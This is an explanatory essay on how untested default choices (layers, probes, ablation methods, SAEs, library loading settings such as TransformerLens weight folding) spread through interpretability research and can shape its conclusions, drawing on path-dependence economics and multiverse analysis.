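# How default choices spread and harden in interpretability research

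## The choices inside an interpretability experiment

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside neural networks. Developers choose how a network is trained, but they don't write the procedure it ends up carrying out. That procedure emerges as training adjusts millions or billions of numerical parameters until the network performs well. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), uses the term "mechanistic interpretability" for work that examines a model's parameters and internal computations in relation to its behaviour. Most of that work now concerns language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude.

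Researchers running an interpretability experiment have to decide many details that their question leaves open, such as which part of the network to examine and which sentences to feed it. A default is a choice that researchers adopt without comparing it with alternatives for their own case. It hardens when it becomes difficult to change or outlasts the reason someone first chose it. To see where defaults can enter, readers need a rough idea of how a language model works and what researchers do to one.

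### How a transformer language model works

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which predict text one token at a time. A token is a word, a fragment of a word or a punctuation mark. The model looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each input token, called the token's embedding, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) most closely studies Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers.

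Each layer has two parts, attention and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Attention moves information between token positions. It consists of several attention heads that run in parallel. Each head computes weights over the current and earlier positions and brings in a weighted mixture of what those positions hold. In "The city of Paris is in France", a head at "France" can fetch information from "Paris", but a head at "Paris" cannot fetch information from "France" because "France" comes later. The MLP works on one position at a time. It maps that position's vector into a larger space, applies a simple nonlinear function and maps the result back.

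Neither part overwrites the vector it receives. Each computes an update and adds it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector at each position the residual stream, and treat it as a channel through which all the layers communicate. Leaving out some rescaling steps, the residual stream after layer ℓ is

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell), \qquad h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}).$$

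The residual stream at any layer is the sum of the original embedding and everything that earlier heads and MLPs have added. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole space, and adjusting the matrices that read from and write to it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. No single coordinate therefore has a guaranteed meaning, which is one reason researchers look for directions in the space instead.

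After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream by an "unembedding" matrix, which gives every token in its vocabulary a logit, a raw score for whether that token comes next. Exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of the exponentials turns the logits into probabilities.

An activation is the vector that the network computes at a given layer and token position. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, so a ten-token statement produces 320 activations in its residual stream, or about 1.3 million numbers. Because models differ in their number of layers, researchers often compare layers across models by relative depth, which is a layer's index divided by the number of layers. Layer 16 of 32 has a relative depth of 0.5.

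### Reading, changing, removing and decomposing activations

A probe is a small classifier that reads a property from activations. The researcher runs the model on labelled examples, say true and false statements, stores the activation h from one layer and position for each, and fits a direction w that separates the two groups. In the logistic probe that Poulis and colleagues use, the estimated probability that a statement is true is

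$$p = \sigma\big(w \cdot (h - \mu)\big),$$

where μ is the average activation over the training examples and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The language model itself stays as it was. A high probe score means that the information is there in a readable form. It does not mean that later layers use it, a gap to which Barez and colleagues return several times.

To find out whether a direction matters to the output, a researcher has to intervene. A steering vector v is a direction that the researcher adds to the activations while the model runs:

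$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v.$$

The number α sets the strength. A common choice for v is the difference in means, which is the average activation on one class of examples minus the average on the other. Researchers can also use the same vector as a probe by measuring how far a new activation points along it.

Ablation removes a component's contribution by replacing its output with something uninformative: zero, an average over many inputs, or the value from a different input. Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with its value from another run, chosen so that the two inputs differ in one respect. For either operation the effect is a simple subtraction,

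$$\text{effect} = M(\text{normal run}) - M(\text{altered run}),$$

where M is some measure of the output, often a difference between two logits. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, give a compact example of patching. Their prompt contains two statements already marked TRUE or FALSE and ends with an unmarked one, "The city of Chicago is in Canada." They run the model on a twin prompt in which "Toronto" replaces "Chicago", so that the last statement becomes true, and store its activations. Then they rerun the Chicago prompt many times, each time swapping in the stored activation for one layer and one position, and record how far the answer moves from FALSE towards TRUE. The positions and layers where it moves most are the candidates for further study.

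Researchers also use ablation to test circuits. A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections hypothesized to carry out a particular task. Its faithfulness is how much of the full model's behaviour on the task remains when researchers ablate everything outside the circuit.

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, starts without any labelled property. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild activations from a large dictionary of directions, or features, of which only a few are active at once. An encoder turns the activation h into a long list z of feature strengths, mostly zeros, and a decoder turns z back into an approximation ĥ. In the basic version, training minimises

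$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|,$$

so that the SAE pays once for inaccuracy and once for using features. The coefficient λ sets the exchange rate between the two. Other versions drop the penalty and simply keep the k strongest features. The hope is that each feature corresponds to something a person can recognise, though someone still has to look at the texts that activate it and give it a label.

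An SAE's width is the number of features in its dictionary. The expansion factor is the width divided by the activation's dimension, so an SAE trained on vectors of 4,096 numbers with an expansion factor of 8 has 32,768 features. Sparsity is measured by L0, the average number of features active per token.

### An imagined study of truth

Suppose a researcher wants to find out if a model represents whether a statement is true. Several groups have published work on nearly this question, and researchers have used each of the options below.

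The researcher has to choose which models to study. Poulis and colleagues use four from the Llama and Gemma families. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) run their main experiments on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and repeat the key ones on smaller Llama and Qwen models. Many models also come in two versions, a base model trained only to predict text and a chat model with further training, and the researcher may study one or both.

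The next choice is where in the model to read activations. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares ten probes for truth or lying on the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and they use eight different layers, from 18 to 36. Within a layer, researchers usually read the residual stream, but *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) reads the attention and MLP outputs separately.

A statement also has many tokens, each with its own activation. Poulis and colleagues read the activation at the final full stop, reasoning that this position can draw on the whole sentence. Other options are to use the last word or average over all the tokens. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) objects to relying on the last token. It argues that the natural place to look is where the wording first settles what the statement claims, and that the researcher does not know in advance which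 position that is.

Ying and colleagues consider three kinds of probe. Logistic regression fits the boundary that best separates the two groups. Difference in means uses the line joining their centres. Linear discriminant analysis starts from the difference in means and corrects it for directions along which the activations vary regardless of the label. All three are linear, so each amounts to a single direction. A small neural network could pick up more complicated patterns, but there would be some doubt about whether it found the property in the activations or computed it from them.

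The researcher then needs statements. Marks and Tegmark use, among others, the locations of cities, the meanings of Spanish words and comparisons between numbers ("Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four"), with negated versions of some sets. Poulis and colleagues add counting tasks and arithmetic, and present statements both bare and with an instruction to assess whether they are correct. Ying and colleagues cover five kinds of truth, including what is true within a work of fiction and what is ethically right. Whatever the statements, the researcher has to decide whether to label them only as true or false or to add a third label, "neither", as *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* proposes. The researcher also has to decide whether to test the probe on the kind of statement it was trained on or on a different kind.

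The obvious score for a probe is accuracy, the share of statements it classifies correctly, but accuracy depends on the cut-off chosen between "true" and "false". AUROC doesn't depend on a cut-off. It is the chance that a randomly picked true statement gets a higher probe score than a randomly picked false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A researcher interested in causes may prefer to steer the model along the probe's direction and measure how its output changes. Marks and Tegmark divide the shift that steering produces on false statements by the gap between true and false statements without steering, so 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model labels false statements TRUE as confidently as it labels true ones.

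A probe's score means little without a baseline. One option is to train the same probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy there, to account for the probe's capacity to fit any labels. Another is to ask the model directly, with a few worked examples in the prompt, and see whether the probe does better. Marks and Tegmark use the second baseline, and they also train probes on text that makes no factual claim and ends in either a likely or an unlikely token. These probes help separate truth from plausibility, which often go together.

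### Counting the combinations

The table includes a modest number of these options at each step. To keep the arithmetic simple, it uses 32 layers for all four models, although not all of them have 32.

| Choice | Options | Number | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | four open models | 4 | 4 |
| Layer | every fourth layer of 32 | 8 | 32 |
| Token position | last word, final full stop, average over all tokens | 3 | 96 |
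| Probe | logistic regression, difference in means, linear discriminant analysis | 3 | 288 |
| Prompts | four sets of statements, each with and without an instruction | 8 | 2,304 |
| Score | accuracy, AUROC, effect of steering | 3 | 6,912 |
| Baseline | random labels, direct prompting, probe trained on likely text | 3 | 20,736 |

Some of these combinations take more compute than others. The first five rows give 2,304 different probes to train, and computing both accuracy and AUROC for a finished probe takes almost no extra work. Steering requires running the model again and adds the choice of strength α, which is not in the table. A full sweep over layers (a sweep runs the same experiment at many values of one setting) would use all 32 instead of 8 and raise the table's total to 82,944. Looking for a truth feature with SAEs as well, at three widths and three sparsity levels, would mean training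 nine SAEs for each layer and model, or 288 even with only eight layers per model.

Storage is also a constraint. At two bytes per number, the residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B takes up about 26 gigabytes for 10,000 statements of ten tokens each. For their 70-billion-parameter models, Ying and colleagues keep activations from only every fifth layer to save compute and storage.

Published counts are of a similar size. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, lists the options for finding a circuit, all taken from existing implementations: seven search methods, 22 combinations of ablation and replacement input, two prompt variants, five random samples of prompts, four scores and three size thresholds. Together these give 18,480 combinations for one model and one task. Mahale ran most of them, but on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with only 12 layers. The same problem occurs outside neural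 network research. In software engineering, *Exploring the Garden of Forking Paths in Empirical Software Engineering Research* (2025) gets 3,072 possible analyses of a single dataset from nine decisions.

Tuning one choice at a time cuts the work to 32 runs, because the numbers of options in the table add up instead of multiplying. This assumes that the choices do not interact. For example, the layer that suits logistic regression on the last word must also suit a difference in means averaged over the sentence. While one setting varies, the other six need values that the researcher has not yet tested. The easiest place to find them is an earlier paper, or the code and SAEs released with it.

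## What makes a choice a default, and how defaults become hard to change

A setting taken from an earlier paper may be a finding, a standard, a habit or a default. It is a finding if the earlier researchers tried a range of options and reported how each performed. It is a standard if people in the field openly agreed on it so that they could compare results, which it lets them do even when another option would have worked equally well. It is a habit if it is used by one group, whose members share code and have never had a reason to revisit it. It is a default if it has spread beyond one group without the field openly agreeing on it.

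The same number can be a finding in one paper and a default in the next. Three questions help a reader to tell which it is:

1. Did the researchers compare the choice with alternatives on their own model and task?
2. Do they state a reason for it?
3. Does the reason hold for their model and task?

A choice is a default if researchers neither compared it with alternatives nor openly agreed on it. The questions about reasons help a reader judge how much to worry about a default. Nobody can compare everything, and a default is usually harmless when there is a good reason for it that clearly applies.

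Suppose one group sweeps all 32 layers of a model and gets its best probe at layer 14. A second group then trains a probe at layer 14 of a 48-layer model and cites the sweep. Layer 14 is a finding for the first group but a default for the second, because the comparison and reason the second group can offer both concern a different network. Converting to relative depth would give layer 21 (14/32 of 48), which is more plausible but still a guess. The second group could check it by trying a handful of layers on either side of 21.

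In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) studied attention heads that attend to the previous token, scoring each head by the average share of its attention that goes there. Trott also tried an alternative score, which divides that share by the attention a token gives to itself. The two scores led to the same conclusions about when such heads form during training, but not about where in the model they are. The comparison therefore supports reusing the first score to study timing but not position, although the citation would look the same in either case.

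Some choices fail all three questions because nobody noticed making them. In *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) point out that researchers who average over several random seeds (the starting points for the random numbers used in training) have implicitly decided that differences between seeds are noise. They also object that researchers usually present their results as findings about language models in general, even though the training data, where developers have described it, is often at least 90% English.

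### How a setting spreads

Default choices spread most visibly through citation. Researchers write that they follow an earlier paper, and a reader who wants the original reason for a choice can trace it back through the citations, sometimes across several papers. Defaults also spread through software libraries and tutorials, whose users may adopt a setting without knowing it is there.

Released weights spread several choices at once. Anyone who downloads a trained SAE also accepts the layer, width and sparsity its developers picked, and can change them only by training another one. Released models similarly influence which networks people study. Trott used Pythia, a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI, because nine random seeds and many intermediate checkpoints were available for several sizes.

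Finally, benchmarks make default tasks harder to change. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) evaluates interpretability research by running its code. It includes replication tasks on predicting indirect objects, comparing years and completing argument names in Python documentation. All three come from circuit papers published in 2023. Using them is reasonable because a replication test needs published results, but the benchmark also gives researchers another occasion to work on the same three behaviours.

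### Path dependence

Economists have studied a similar process in technology. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, calls a sequence of events path-dependent when much earlier events, including chance ones, can have an important influence on the outcome. His example is the typewriter keyboard. Christopher Sholes rearranged the keys of his early machine to stop its typebars from jamming, and Remington's mechanics had almost completed the QWERTY layout by 1873. By the mid-1890s, typewriter makers had designs that no longer needed this layout, but the industry was settling on it anyway.

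David attributes this to touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s and which instructors taught on QWERTY from the start. Three conditions then held QWERTY in place. Keyboards and typists' skills had to match, which David calls technical interrelatedness. Each additional QWERTY machine made QWERTY training more worthwhile, and vice versa, so the whole system's costs fell as it grew. Typists could not easily unlearn a layout, but manufacturers could change theirs cheaply.

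Three things make defaults hard to change in interpretability research. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on layer 12 is of little use at layer 20. Each result published at one setting gives the next researcher who uses that setting more to compare with. And the money spent training a set of SAEs can't be recovered, even if another layer later turns out to be better.

*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) presents a simple model of competition between two technologies, A and B. Half the adopters naturally prefer A and half prefer B, they arrive in random order, and each technology becomes more valuable as more people adopt it. Once one technology gets far enough ahead, even adopters who naturally prefer the other choose the leader.

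In a simplified example of this mechanism, ten laboratories choose, one after another, between two equally good ablation methods, A and B. Five prefer A and five prefer B, perhaps because of the code they already have. Each laboratory gives its preferred method 10 points and the other 8, then adds one point to each method for every earlier laboratory that chose it. The table shows the same ten laboratories choosing in one order and then in reverse.

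| Position in line | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference, original order | A | B | A | A | A | B | B | B | B | A |
| Choice | A | B | A | A | A | A | A | A | A | A |
| Preference, reverse order | A | B | B | B | B | A | A | A | B | A |
| Choice | A | B | B | B | B | B | B | B | B | B |

In the original order, the sixth laboratory prefers B. But four laboratories have chosen A and one has chosen B, so A is worth 8 + 4 = 12 points to it and B only 10 + 1 = 11. It chooses A, and so does every laboratory after it, because a lead of three outweighs a preference for the other method. A ends with nine of the ten users, or B does if the order is reversed. If laboratories kept joining indefinitely, each equally likely to prefer either method, one method would gain a lead of three after nine choices on average. The first laboratory's choice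 alone would raise its method's chance of gaining that lead first from one half to two thirds.

Nothing is lost in this example, because the methods are equally good. Arthur also considered cases in which the worse option wins. Puffert's encyclopedia article *Path Dependence* reproduces payoffs from the later, better-known version of Arthur's paper. Technology A is worth 10 to its first adopter and gains 1 for every ten adoptions, while B starts at 4 and gains 3. B would overtake A after 30 adoptions, and after 90 it would be worth 31, compared with 19 for A. But each newcomer compares A with an unused B and picks A, so nobody adopts B.

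Liebowitz and Margolis doubt that this happens often. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), they separate three claims that people call path dependence. Early choices may persist without doing any harm. They may prove regrettable, though nobody could have known at the time. Or people may end up with an inferior option even though they had the knowledge and the means to do better. Only this last claim implies an avoidable mistake, and Liebowitz and Margolis argue that it is very hard to establish. People who can foresee a better outcome have a reason to coordinate on it, and the owner of a superior product can sell it cheaply at first to build a following.

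Liebowitz and Margolis also attacked the keyboard example. David had cited US Navy experiments in which the rival Dvorak layout repaid the cost of retraining typists within ten days. In *The Fable of the Keys*, Liebowitz and Margolis found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior. Puffert reports that they showed the experiments to be dubious and cited other studies that put Dvorak's advantage at 2 to 6% at most. Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *QWERTY the search for optimality and IP complementarity*, count QWERTY's supposed inefficiency among the misconceptions that David's article helped to establish. David replied in *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics* (1997) that the three-way classification is of limited use for studying history. Puffert adds that Liebowitz and Margolis never addressed David's explanation that QWERTY won through typing instruction. Chance may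 therefore have played a part in QWERTY's victory, but there is little evidence that it was the worse layout.

In interpretability too, a default's popularity is no evidence that it is a bad choice, and only a comparison can show that. But the corrective forces that Liebowitz and Margolis describe are weaker in research. Nobody owns a layer or an ablation method, so nobody can profit by subsidising a better one, and researchers can hardly foresee which option is better if they rely on the default and skip the experiment. A poor default is most likely to last when switching takes a lot of work. Changing the layer in a probing script takes minutes, but changing the layer for which a whole community has trained and labelled SAEs could take months.

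### Do untested defaults weaken conclusions?

The worry about defaults does not require that any of them be inferior. It can be put as an argument with four premises:

1. For many choices in an experiment, researchers could defend more than one option.
2. The option they take can change the conclusion.
3. If later studies all take the same option, their agreement does not reveal this dependence.
4. Readers nevertheless take the conclusion to be about the model, or about language models in general.

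When papers that agree on a conclusion all use the same method, the field has less support for that conclusion than the number of papers suggests. Twenty papers that use the same ablation method may all test a hypothesis, but they don't test whether the choice of method affects the result.

Most people would agree that several options are usually defensible. Short et al. (2026), in *Multicurious*, a guide for researchers in several disciplines, observe that methodological choices are often defensible but rarely have a strong theoretical rationale. The claim that the choice can change the conclusion does need evidence, because the default does no harm in settings where that claim is false.

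Mahale's experiment on GPT-2 small gives the most direct evidence. Mahale ran 15,840 of the planned combinations of settings on one well-known task, in which the model predicts who receives an object. Fewer than half, 7,561, gave a circuit that met the study's threshold. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement about its size and the part of the model where most of it lies. Two combinations picked at random gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement, from 41.1% of the combinations, was that a large circuit in the early layers produces the behaviour. The second most common, from 28.5%, was that a small circuit in the late layers produces it.

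Part of this disagreement is about circuit size. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and dropped size from the statement, the disagreement fell to 27.1%. That is still high for a question as coarse as whether a behaviour belongs to early, middle or late layers.

Other researchers have found circuits to be much more stable. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) repeated a circuit search with three random seeds and different subsets of examples. The overlap between the resulting circuits (shared connections as a fraction of all connections in either circuit) was between 0.8 and 1, while Mahale's median overlap was 0.04. The two results are compatible because most of the variation in Mahale's study came from choices of method, which the animacy study held constant. The seed in Mahale's study decided only which prompts went into the sample, and fixing it reduced disagreement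 between statements by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

*Certified Circuits* (2026) cites earlier work by Méloux and colleagues in which a popular search method gave substantially different circuits from run to run on the same data. As a remedy, the paper proposes repeating the search on many randomly thinned versions of the dataset. On image models, circuits found this way had an average overlap of 0.97 across 40 seeds. Researchers can check this stability using only the default method, so high agreement between seeds does not show whether another method would find the same circuit.

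Two circuits can look different and still do the same job, as *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports when the inputs vary and the task stays fixed. Mahale tested for this by checking which examples each circuit got right. Pairs of circuits agreed on 60% of examples, but almost all of that agreement would be expected by chance given how often each was right. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance (0 is chance level, 1 is perfect), was 0.015. So the circuits in Mahale's study were not interchangeable. Whether the same holds for other models is still open, because Mahale has planned a replication on a second model but has not yet run it.

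### What shared settings are good for

Defaults also have advantages. When two groups use the same layer, prompts and score, a difference between their results is more likely to come from what they set out to study. Mahale chose GPT-2 small partly for this reason, since the study extends earlier work on models of that size. Shared settings also save compute, and a small group may be unable to run an experiment without them.

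Defaults can also limit selective reporting. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) recounts that Simmons and colleagues introduced the term "researcher degrees of freedom" for decisions researchers make during a study that can change its result. Trying twenty layers and reporting only the best can make a weak effect look strong. The problem can arise without dishonesty or repeated attempts. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken call it a "garden of forking paths". *ForkSCOPE* (2026), a study of how AI agents analyse data, summarises their argument that a single test can mislead if the researcher chose it after looking at the data, because other data would have led to another test. A researcher who uses the field's usual layer has less opportunity to choose one based on the results.

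These advantages are strongest for a standard, which people have agreed on openly and can revise. A default has some of them by accident. It guards against selective reporting in a similar way to preregistration, in which researchers publish their analysis plan before they see the data. Steegen et al. (2016), in *Increasing Transparency*, note that preregistration stops researchers from making choices based on the results, but leaves those choices as arbitrary as before. The reader still sees the results of only one combination of choices, and doesn't know what the others would have produced.

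Standardising a single setting may also achieve less than people expect. The measure used to score circuits influenced Mahale's statements more than any other choice, but standardising it would only reduce disagreement from 73.2% to 59.4%. Researchers can also easily standardise the wrong setting. The ablation method and the inputs that supply the replacement values together accounted for 78.8% of the variation in circuit size, but standardising the ablation method reduced disagreement between statements by only three percentage points.

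Similar evidence comes from "many-analyst" projects in the social sciences, in which several teams analyse one dataset to answer the same question. *ForkSCOPE* cites a 2022 project by Breznau and colleagues in which the decisions that the organisers could identify explained 2.6% of the variation in results and left 95.2% unexplained. Even if researchers agreed on the choices that everyone can list, their results might still vary a good deal.

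Both sides agree that a shared setting is useful when people need to compare results, and safe when the conclusion would hold under a different setting. For at least some settings, researchers can check whether it would.

### Sweeps and multiverse analysis

The simplest remedy is for researchers who run a probe at every layer to report all the scores along with the best one. Readers can then see whether the result holds across many layers or at only one, and the next researcher can judge how closely they need to match the chosen layer. Researchers should choose the best layer using one set of examples and report its score on another, since otherwise a layer may come out best by chance.

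A multiverse analysis, which Steegen et al. proposed for psychology, runs every reasonable combination of several settings. *Exploring the Garden of Forking Paths in Empirical Software Engineering Research* explains that researchers often use a sensitivity analysis to show that one assumption does not bias the outcome. A multiverse analysis has the broader aim of showing how much the outcome depends on choices the researchers were free to make.

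Steegen et al. applied it to two published studies of whether women's religiosity changes over the menstrual cycle, and whether the change differs between single women and women in relationships. Before running a test, the original researchers had to decide which days of the cycle count as fertile, how to estimate the start of the next period, whom to exclude, and whether a woman who ticked "dating or involved with only one partner" counts as single. Steegen et al. found alternatives for these decisions, many of them in other papers by the same researchers. This gave 180 combinations for the first study, or 120 after they removed the contradictory ones.

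The original analysis of the first study gave p = 0.012, below the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance, but only 7 of the 120 combinations fell below that threshold. In the second study 88 of 210 did, and the effect mostly disappeared when the analysis counted women who ticked the ambiguous answer as being in a relationship. Steegen et al. suggest that researchers respond to such a result by "deflating" the multiverse, using better measurement or theory to rule options out. Rewording the ambiguous answer would have cut the number of combinations to a third.

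A multiverse analysis still depends on researchers' choices, because someone has to decide which options are reasonable. The tutorial *Crowdsourcing multiverse analyses* warns that researchers can add or omit paths selectively, and proposes asking a wider group of people for the options. *ForkSCOPE* cites a complaint by the psychologists Marco Del Giudice and Steven Gangestad that most published multiverses do not justify the alternatives they include. If many of the alternatives are bad, they can hide a real effect. *Agentic Path Maps* (2026) raises the same concern and adds that AI systems can now generate large numbers of analyses, from which researchers could choose the outcome they like.

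Mahale guarded against some of these problems by drawing every option from existing implementations, fixing the analysis plan in advance, and drafting an abstract for each possible outcome before the run. Even so, the study shows how a pooled figure can mislead. Among circuits of the same size, statements from real circuits disagreed 27% of the time on average, against 42% for random ones. Pooled over all the combinations, statements from real circuits disagreed more often than those from random circuits of matching sizes, which would suggest that the search did worse than choosing circuits at random. The pooled result differed because very large random circuits include every component of the model and so always produce the same statement. Mahale's multiverse was also limited to the options in its software library, which lacks at least one defensible ablation method, and one of the library's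 seven search objectives crashed whenever Mahale ran it.

In interpretability, a full multiverse analysis is realistic for settings that a researcher can change after storing the activations, such as the probe or the score. It is much less realistic for settings that require training another network. For those settings, researchers need to know whether a result from one network can be expected to hold in another.

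### How far mechanistic findings generalise

According to Biderman and colleagues, most circuit studies examine a single model, often at a single checkpoint. Researchers who find a circuit in GPT-2 small typically don't know whether it also exists in GPT-2 medium, or in a GPT-2 small trained from another random seed.

Trott argues that the field has no theory to say when it should, and that people have not been clear about what it would mean for two models to have "the same" circuit. Trott's proposal lists five ways in which components of different models might correspond:

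- **Functional:** they do the same job.
- **Developmental:** they appear at a similar point in training.
- **Positional:** they sit at the same layer, or at the same relative depth.
- **Relational:** they connect to other components in the same way.
- **Configurational:** they occupy a similar region of the space of weights or activations.

A finding can carry over in one of these respects but not in another. Trott tested two of them, timing and position, on the previous-token heads mentioned above. The test covered four sizes of Pythia model, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine random seeds per size and 16 training checkpoints.

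Strong previous-token heads appeared at a very consistent time, after roughly 1,000 training steps (about 2 billion tokens), whatever the seed. Their growth curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of the same model size and 0.95 between sizes. The heads' positions were less predictable. Even among the smallest models, which shared an architecture and training data, the strongest head was in layer 3 in some and layer 4 in others. Across sizes, there was little consistency beyond a tendency to peak in the middle layers. Trott measured only where the heads attend, not what they contribute to the output, and previous-token heads are among the simplest components. Still, the result is discouraging for anyone who wants to apply a layer number from one model to another.

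Larger mechanisms show a similar split. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* describes work by Tigges and colleagues (2024), who followed several circuits through the training of Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. Each circuit's algorithm stayed stable while the individual components that carried it out changed. Circuits may be less consistent across model families. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) compared models of about a billion parameters with different architectures and found different circuits for the same tasks. If this also holds at 70 billion parameters, the paper argues, a circuit found in Llama 3 would not transfer to Claude or GPT-4, and each model would need its own analysis. The paper leaves open whether broad classes of models share more general regularities.

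Trott argues that generalisation will still matter even if automated tools soon let researchers search each new model for its circuits. Researchers would still need a vocabulary for describing how the results differ, Trott says, and being able to predict those differences would itself be a sign of progress. Trott accepts the practical objection that developers rarely release several seeds of the same model, or its intermediate checkpoints, and points to Pythia and OLMo 2, another open family, as the main exceptions. Tigges and colleagues also worked with Pythia, and Mahale's planned replication uses a 160-million-parameter Pythia model. Tests of whether findings generalise have therefore relied heavily on one family of fairly small models.

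## Defaults carried by software, tutorials and coding agents

An experiment on an open model usually starts with a line of code that loads it, and whoever wrote the loading function has already made some of the researcher's choices. One widely used loading function comes from TransformerLens, a Python library that Neel Nanda wrote in 2022 after leaving Anthropic's interpretability team to do independent research. In its README, Nanda recalls finding excellent open-source software for using and training models but very little for examining their internals. He took the library's main ideas from Garcon, a tool that Nelson Elhage and Chris Olah had built at Anthropic.

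TransformerLens adds "hooks" to a model. These are points where a researcher's function can read or replace an activation while the model runs. One command runs a prompt and stores all the activations. The Chicago and Toronto patching experiment described earlier takes only a few more lines of code.

The README lists research that used the library, including work on automated circuit search and the study of Python documentation that later supplied a benchmark task. It also links beginners to the ARENA tutorials, a course by Callum McDougall with exercises and solutions. Nanda recommends the course as "full of snippets to copy". In its notebooks, students build GPT-2 from scratch, find a simple attention circuit and replicate the study of indirect objects. A student can therefore pick up a model, a task and a way of loading the model together, before having a research question.

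### What happened when a model loaded

Until April 2026, the standard loading function changed a model's weights before handing it to the researcher. The changes concern LayerNorm, the main rescaling step that the first section left out of its formula for the residual stream. GPT-2 applies LayerNorm every time an attention layer, an MLP or the unembedding reads from the residual stream. For a residual vector x containing n numbers with mean x̄, it computes

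$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \frac{x - \bar{x}}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2}} \odot w + b.$$

In words, it subtracts the mean, divides by the typical size of what is left, multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight in w and adds a learned bias b. The library's source code, reproduced in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/HookedTransformer.py* (2026), shows four defaults that matter here:

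1. The loader folded w and b into the next set of weights. A matrix multiplication always follows LayerNorm, so multiplying each row of that matrix by the matching entry of w gives the same result. The bias b moves into the next layer's bias in the same way.
2. It centred the weights that write to the residual stream, by subtracting the mean from every vector they can write. LayerNorm subtracts the mean at each reading anyway, so later layers compute exactly what they did before.
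3. It centred the unembedding, by subtracting the average of all the tokens' vectors from each one. For any given input this shifts every logit by the same amount, and the conversion from logits to probabilities cancels a shared shift.
4. Whenever the researcher supplied text, the library put a special start token in front of it.

A model with four dimensions and two possible next tokens, A and B, can show the effect of the first three. Suppose the final residual vector is (5, 5, 1, 1), the LayerNorm weights are (3, 1, 1, 1) and the bias is zero. The unembedding vectors are (1, 0, 0, 0) for A and (0, 1, 0, 0) for B. Subtracting the mean, 3, from the residual vector leaves (2, 2, −2, −2), and dividing that by its root mean square, 2, gives (1, 1, −1, −1). Multiplying by the LayerNorm weights gives (3, 1, −1, −1), so the logits are 3 for A and 1 for B.

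With folding, the unembedding vectors become (3, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0). Their average is (1.5, 0.5, 0, 0), and subtracting it leaves (1.5, −0.5, 0, 0) for A and (−1.5, 0.5, 0, 0) for B. Their dot products with (1, 1, −1, −1) give logits of 1 and −1.

| Quantity | Original weights | Processed weights |
|---|---|---|
| Residual vector | (5, 5, 1, 1) | (2, 2, −2, −2) |
| Its length (norm) | 7.2 | 4 |
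| Logits for A and B | 3 and 1 | 1 and −1 |
| Difference between the logits | 2 | 2 |
| Probability of A | 88% | 88% |

The model makes the same predictions with or without centring. A patching experiment scored by the difference between two logits also gives the same result, but one scored by a single raw logit may not. Adding a steering vector at a fixed strength has the same effect on the output with both sets of weights. If the researcher instead sets the strength to 10% of the residual norm, the vector added to an activation of (5, 5, 1, 1) has length 0.72 without centring and 0.4 with it. Centring can also change the similarity between activations. The vectors (5, 5, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 5, 5) have a cosine similarity of 0.38 before centring and point in exactly opposite directions after it. The change is less extreme in real models, because centring removes only one direction out of hundreds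 or thousands (768 in GPT-2 small). Its size depends on how far the model's activations point along that direction.

Folding prevents an error in direct logit attribution, a method researchers often use to split a logit into contributions from different components. The method multiplies each component's output by a token's unembedding vector. In the example, multiplying the normalised vector (1, 1, −1, −1) by the original unembedding vectors gives 1 for both tokens, while the folded vectors give the correct 3 and 1. A comment in the TransformerLens source code warns that the unfolded version is misleading for this reason.

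The case for centring the residual stream is weaker. TransformerLens' *Further Comments*, a page of notes on the mathematics, answers the question of why it is useful to remove this dimension with "I have no idea! I'm not convinced it is". A later page, TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode*, gives a reason for centring, that it makes the norms of residual vectors easier to interpret. Thousands of notebooks can inherit such a step without anyone having argued for it, though the algebra made that fairly safe in this case.

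Adding a start token changes the input, so it can change every later activation and the output probabilities. The library adds one even for models trained without it. According to a comment in the code, attention heads often attend to the first position when there is no useful information to move from elsewhere, so without a start token, information from the first real token gets lost. The comment also says that a start token "empirically seems to give better results", but cites no experiment. The start token also shifts every other token by one position, which the documentation lists as the usual cause of off-by-one errors.

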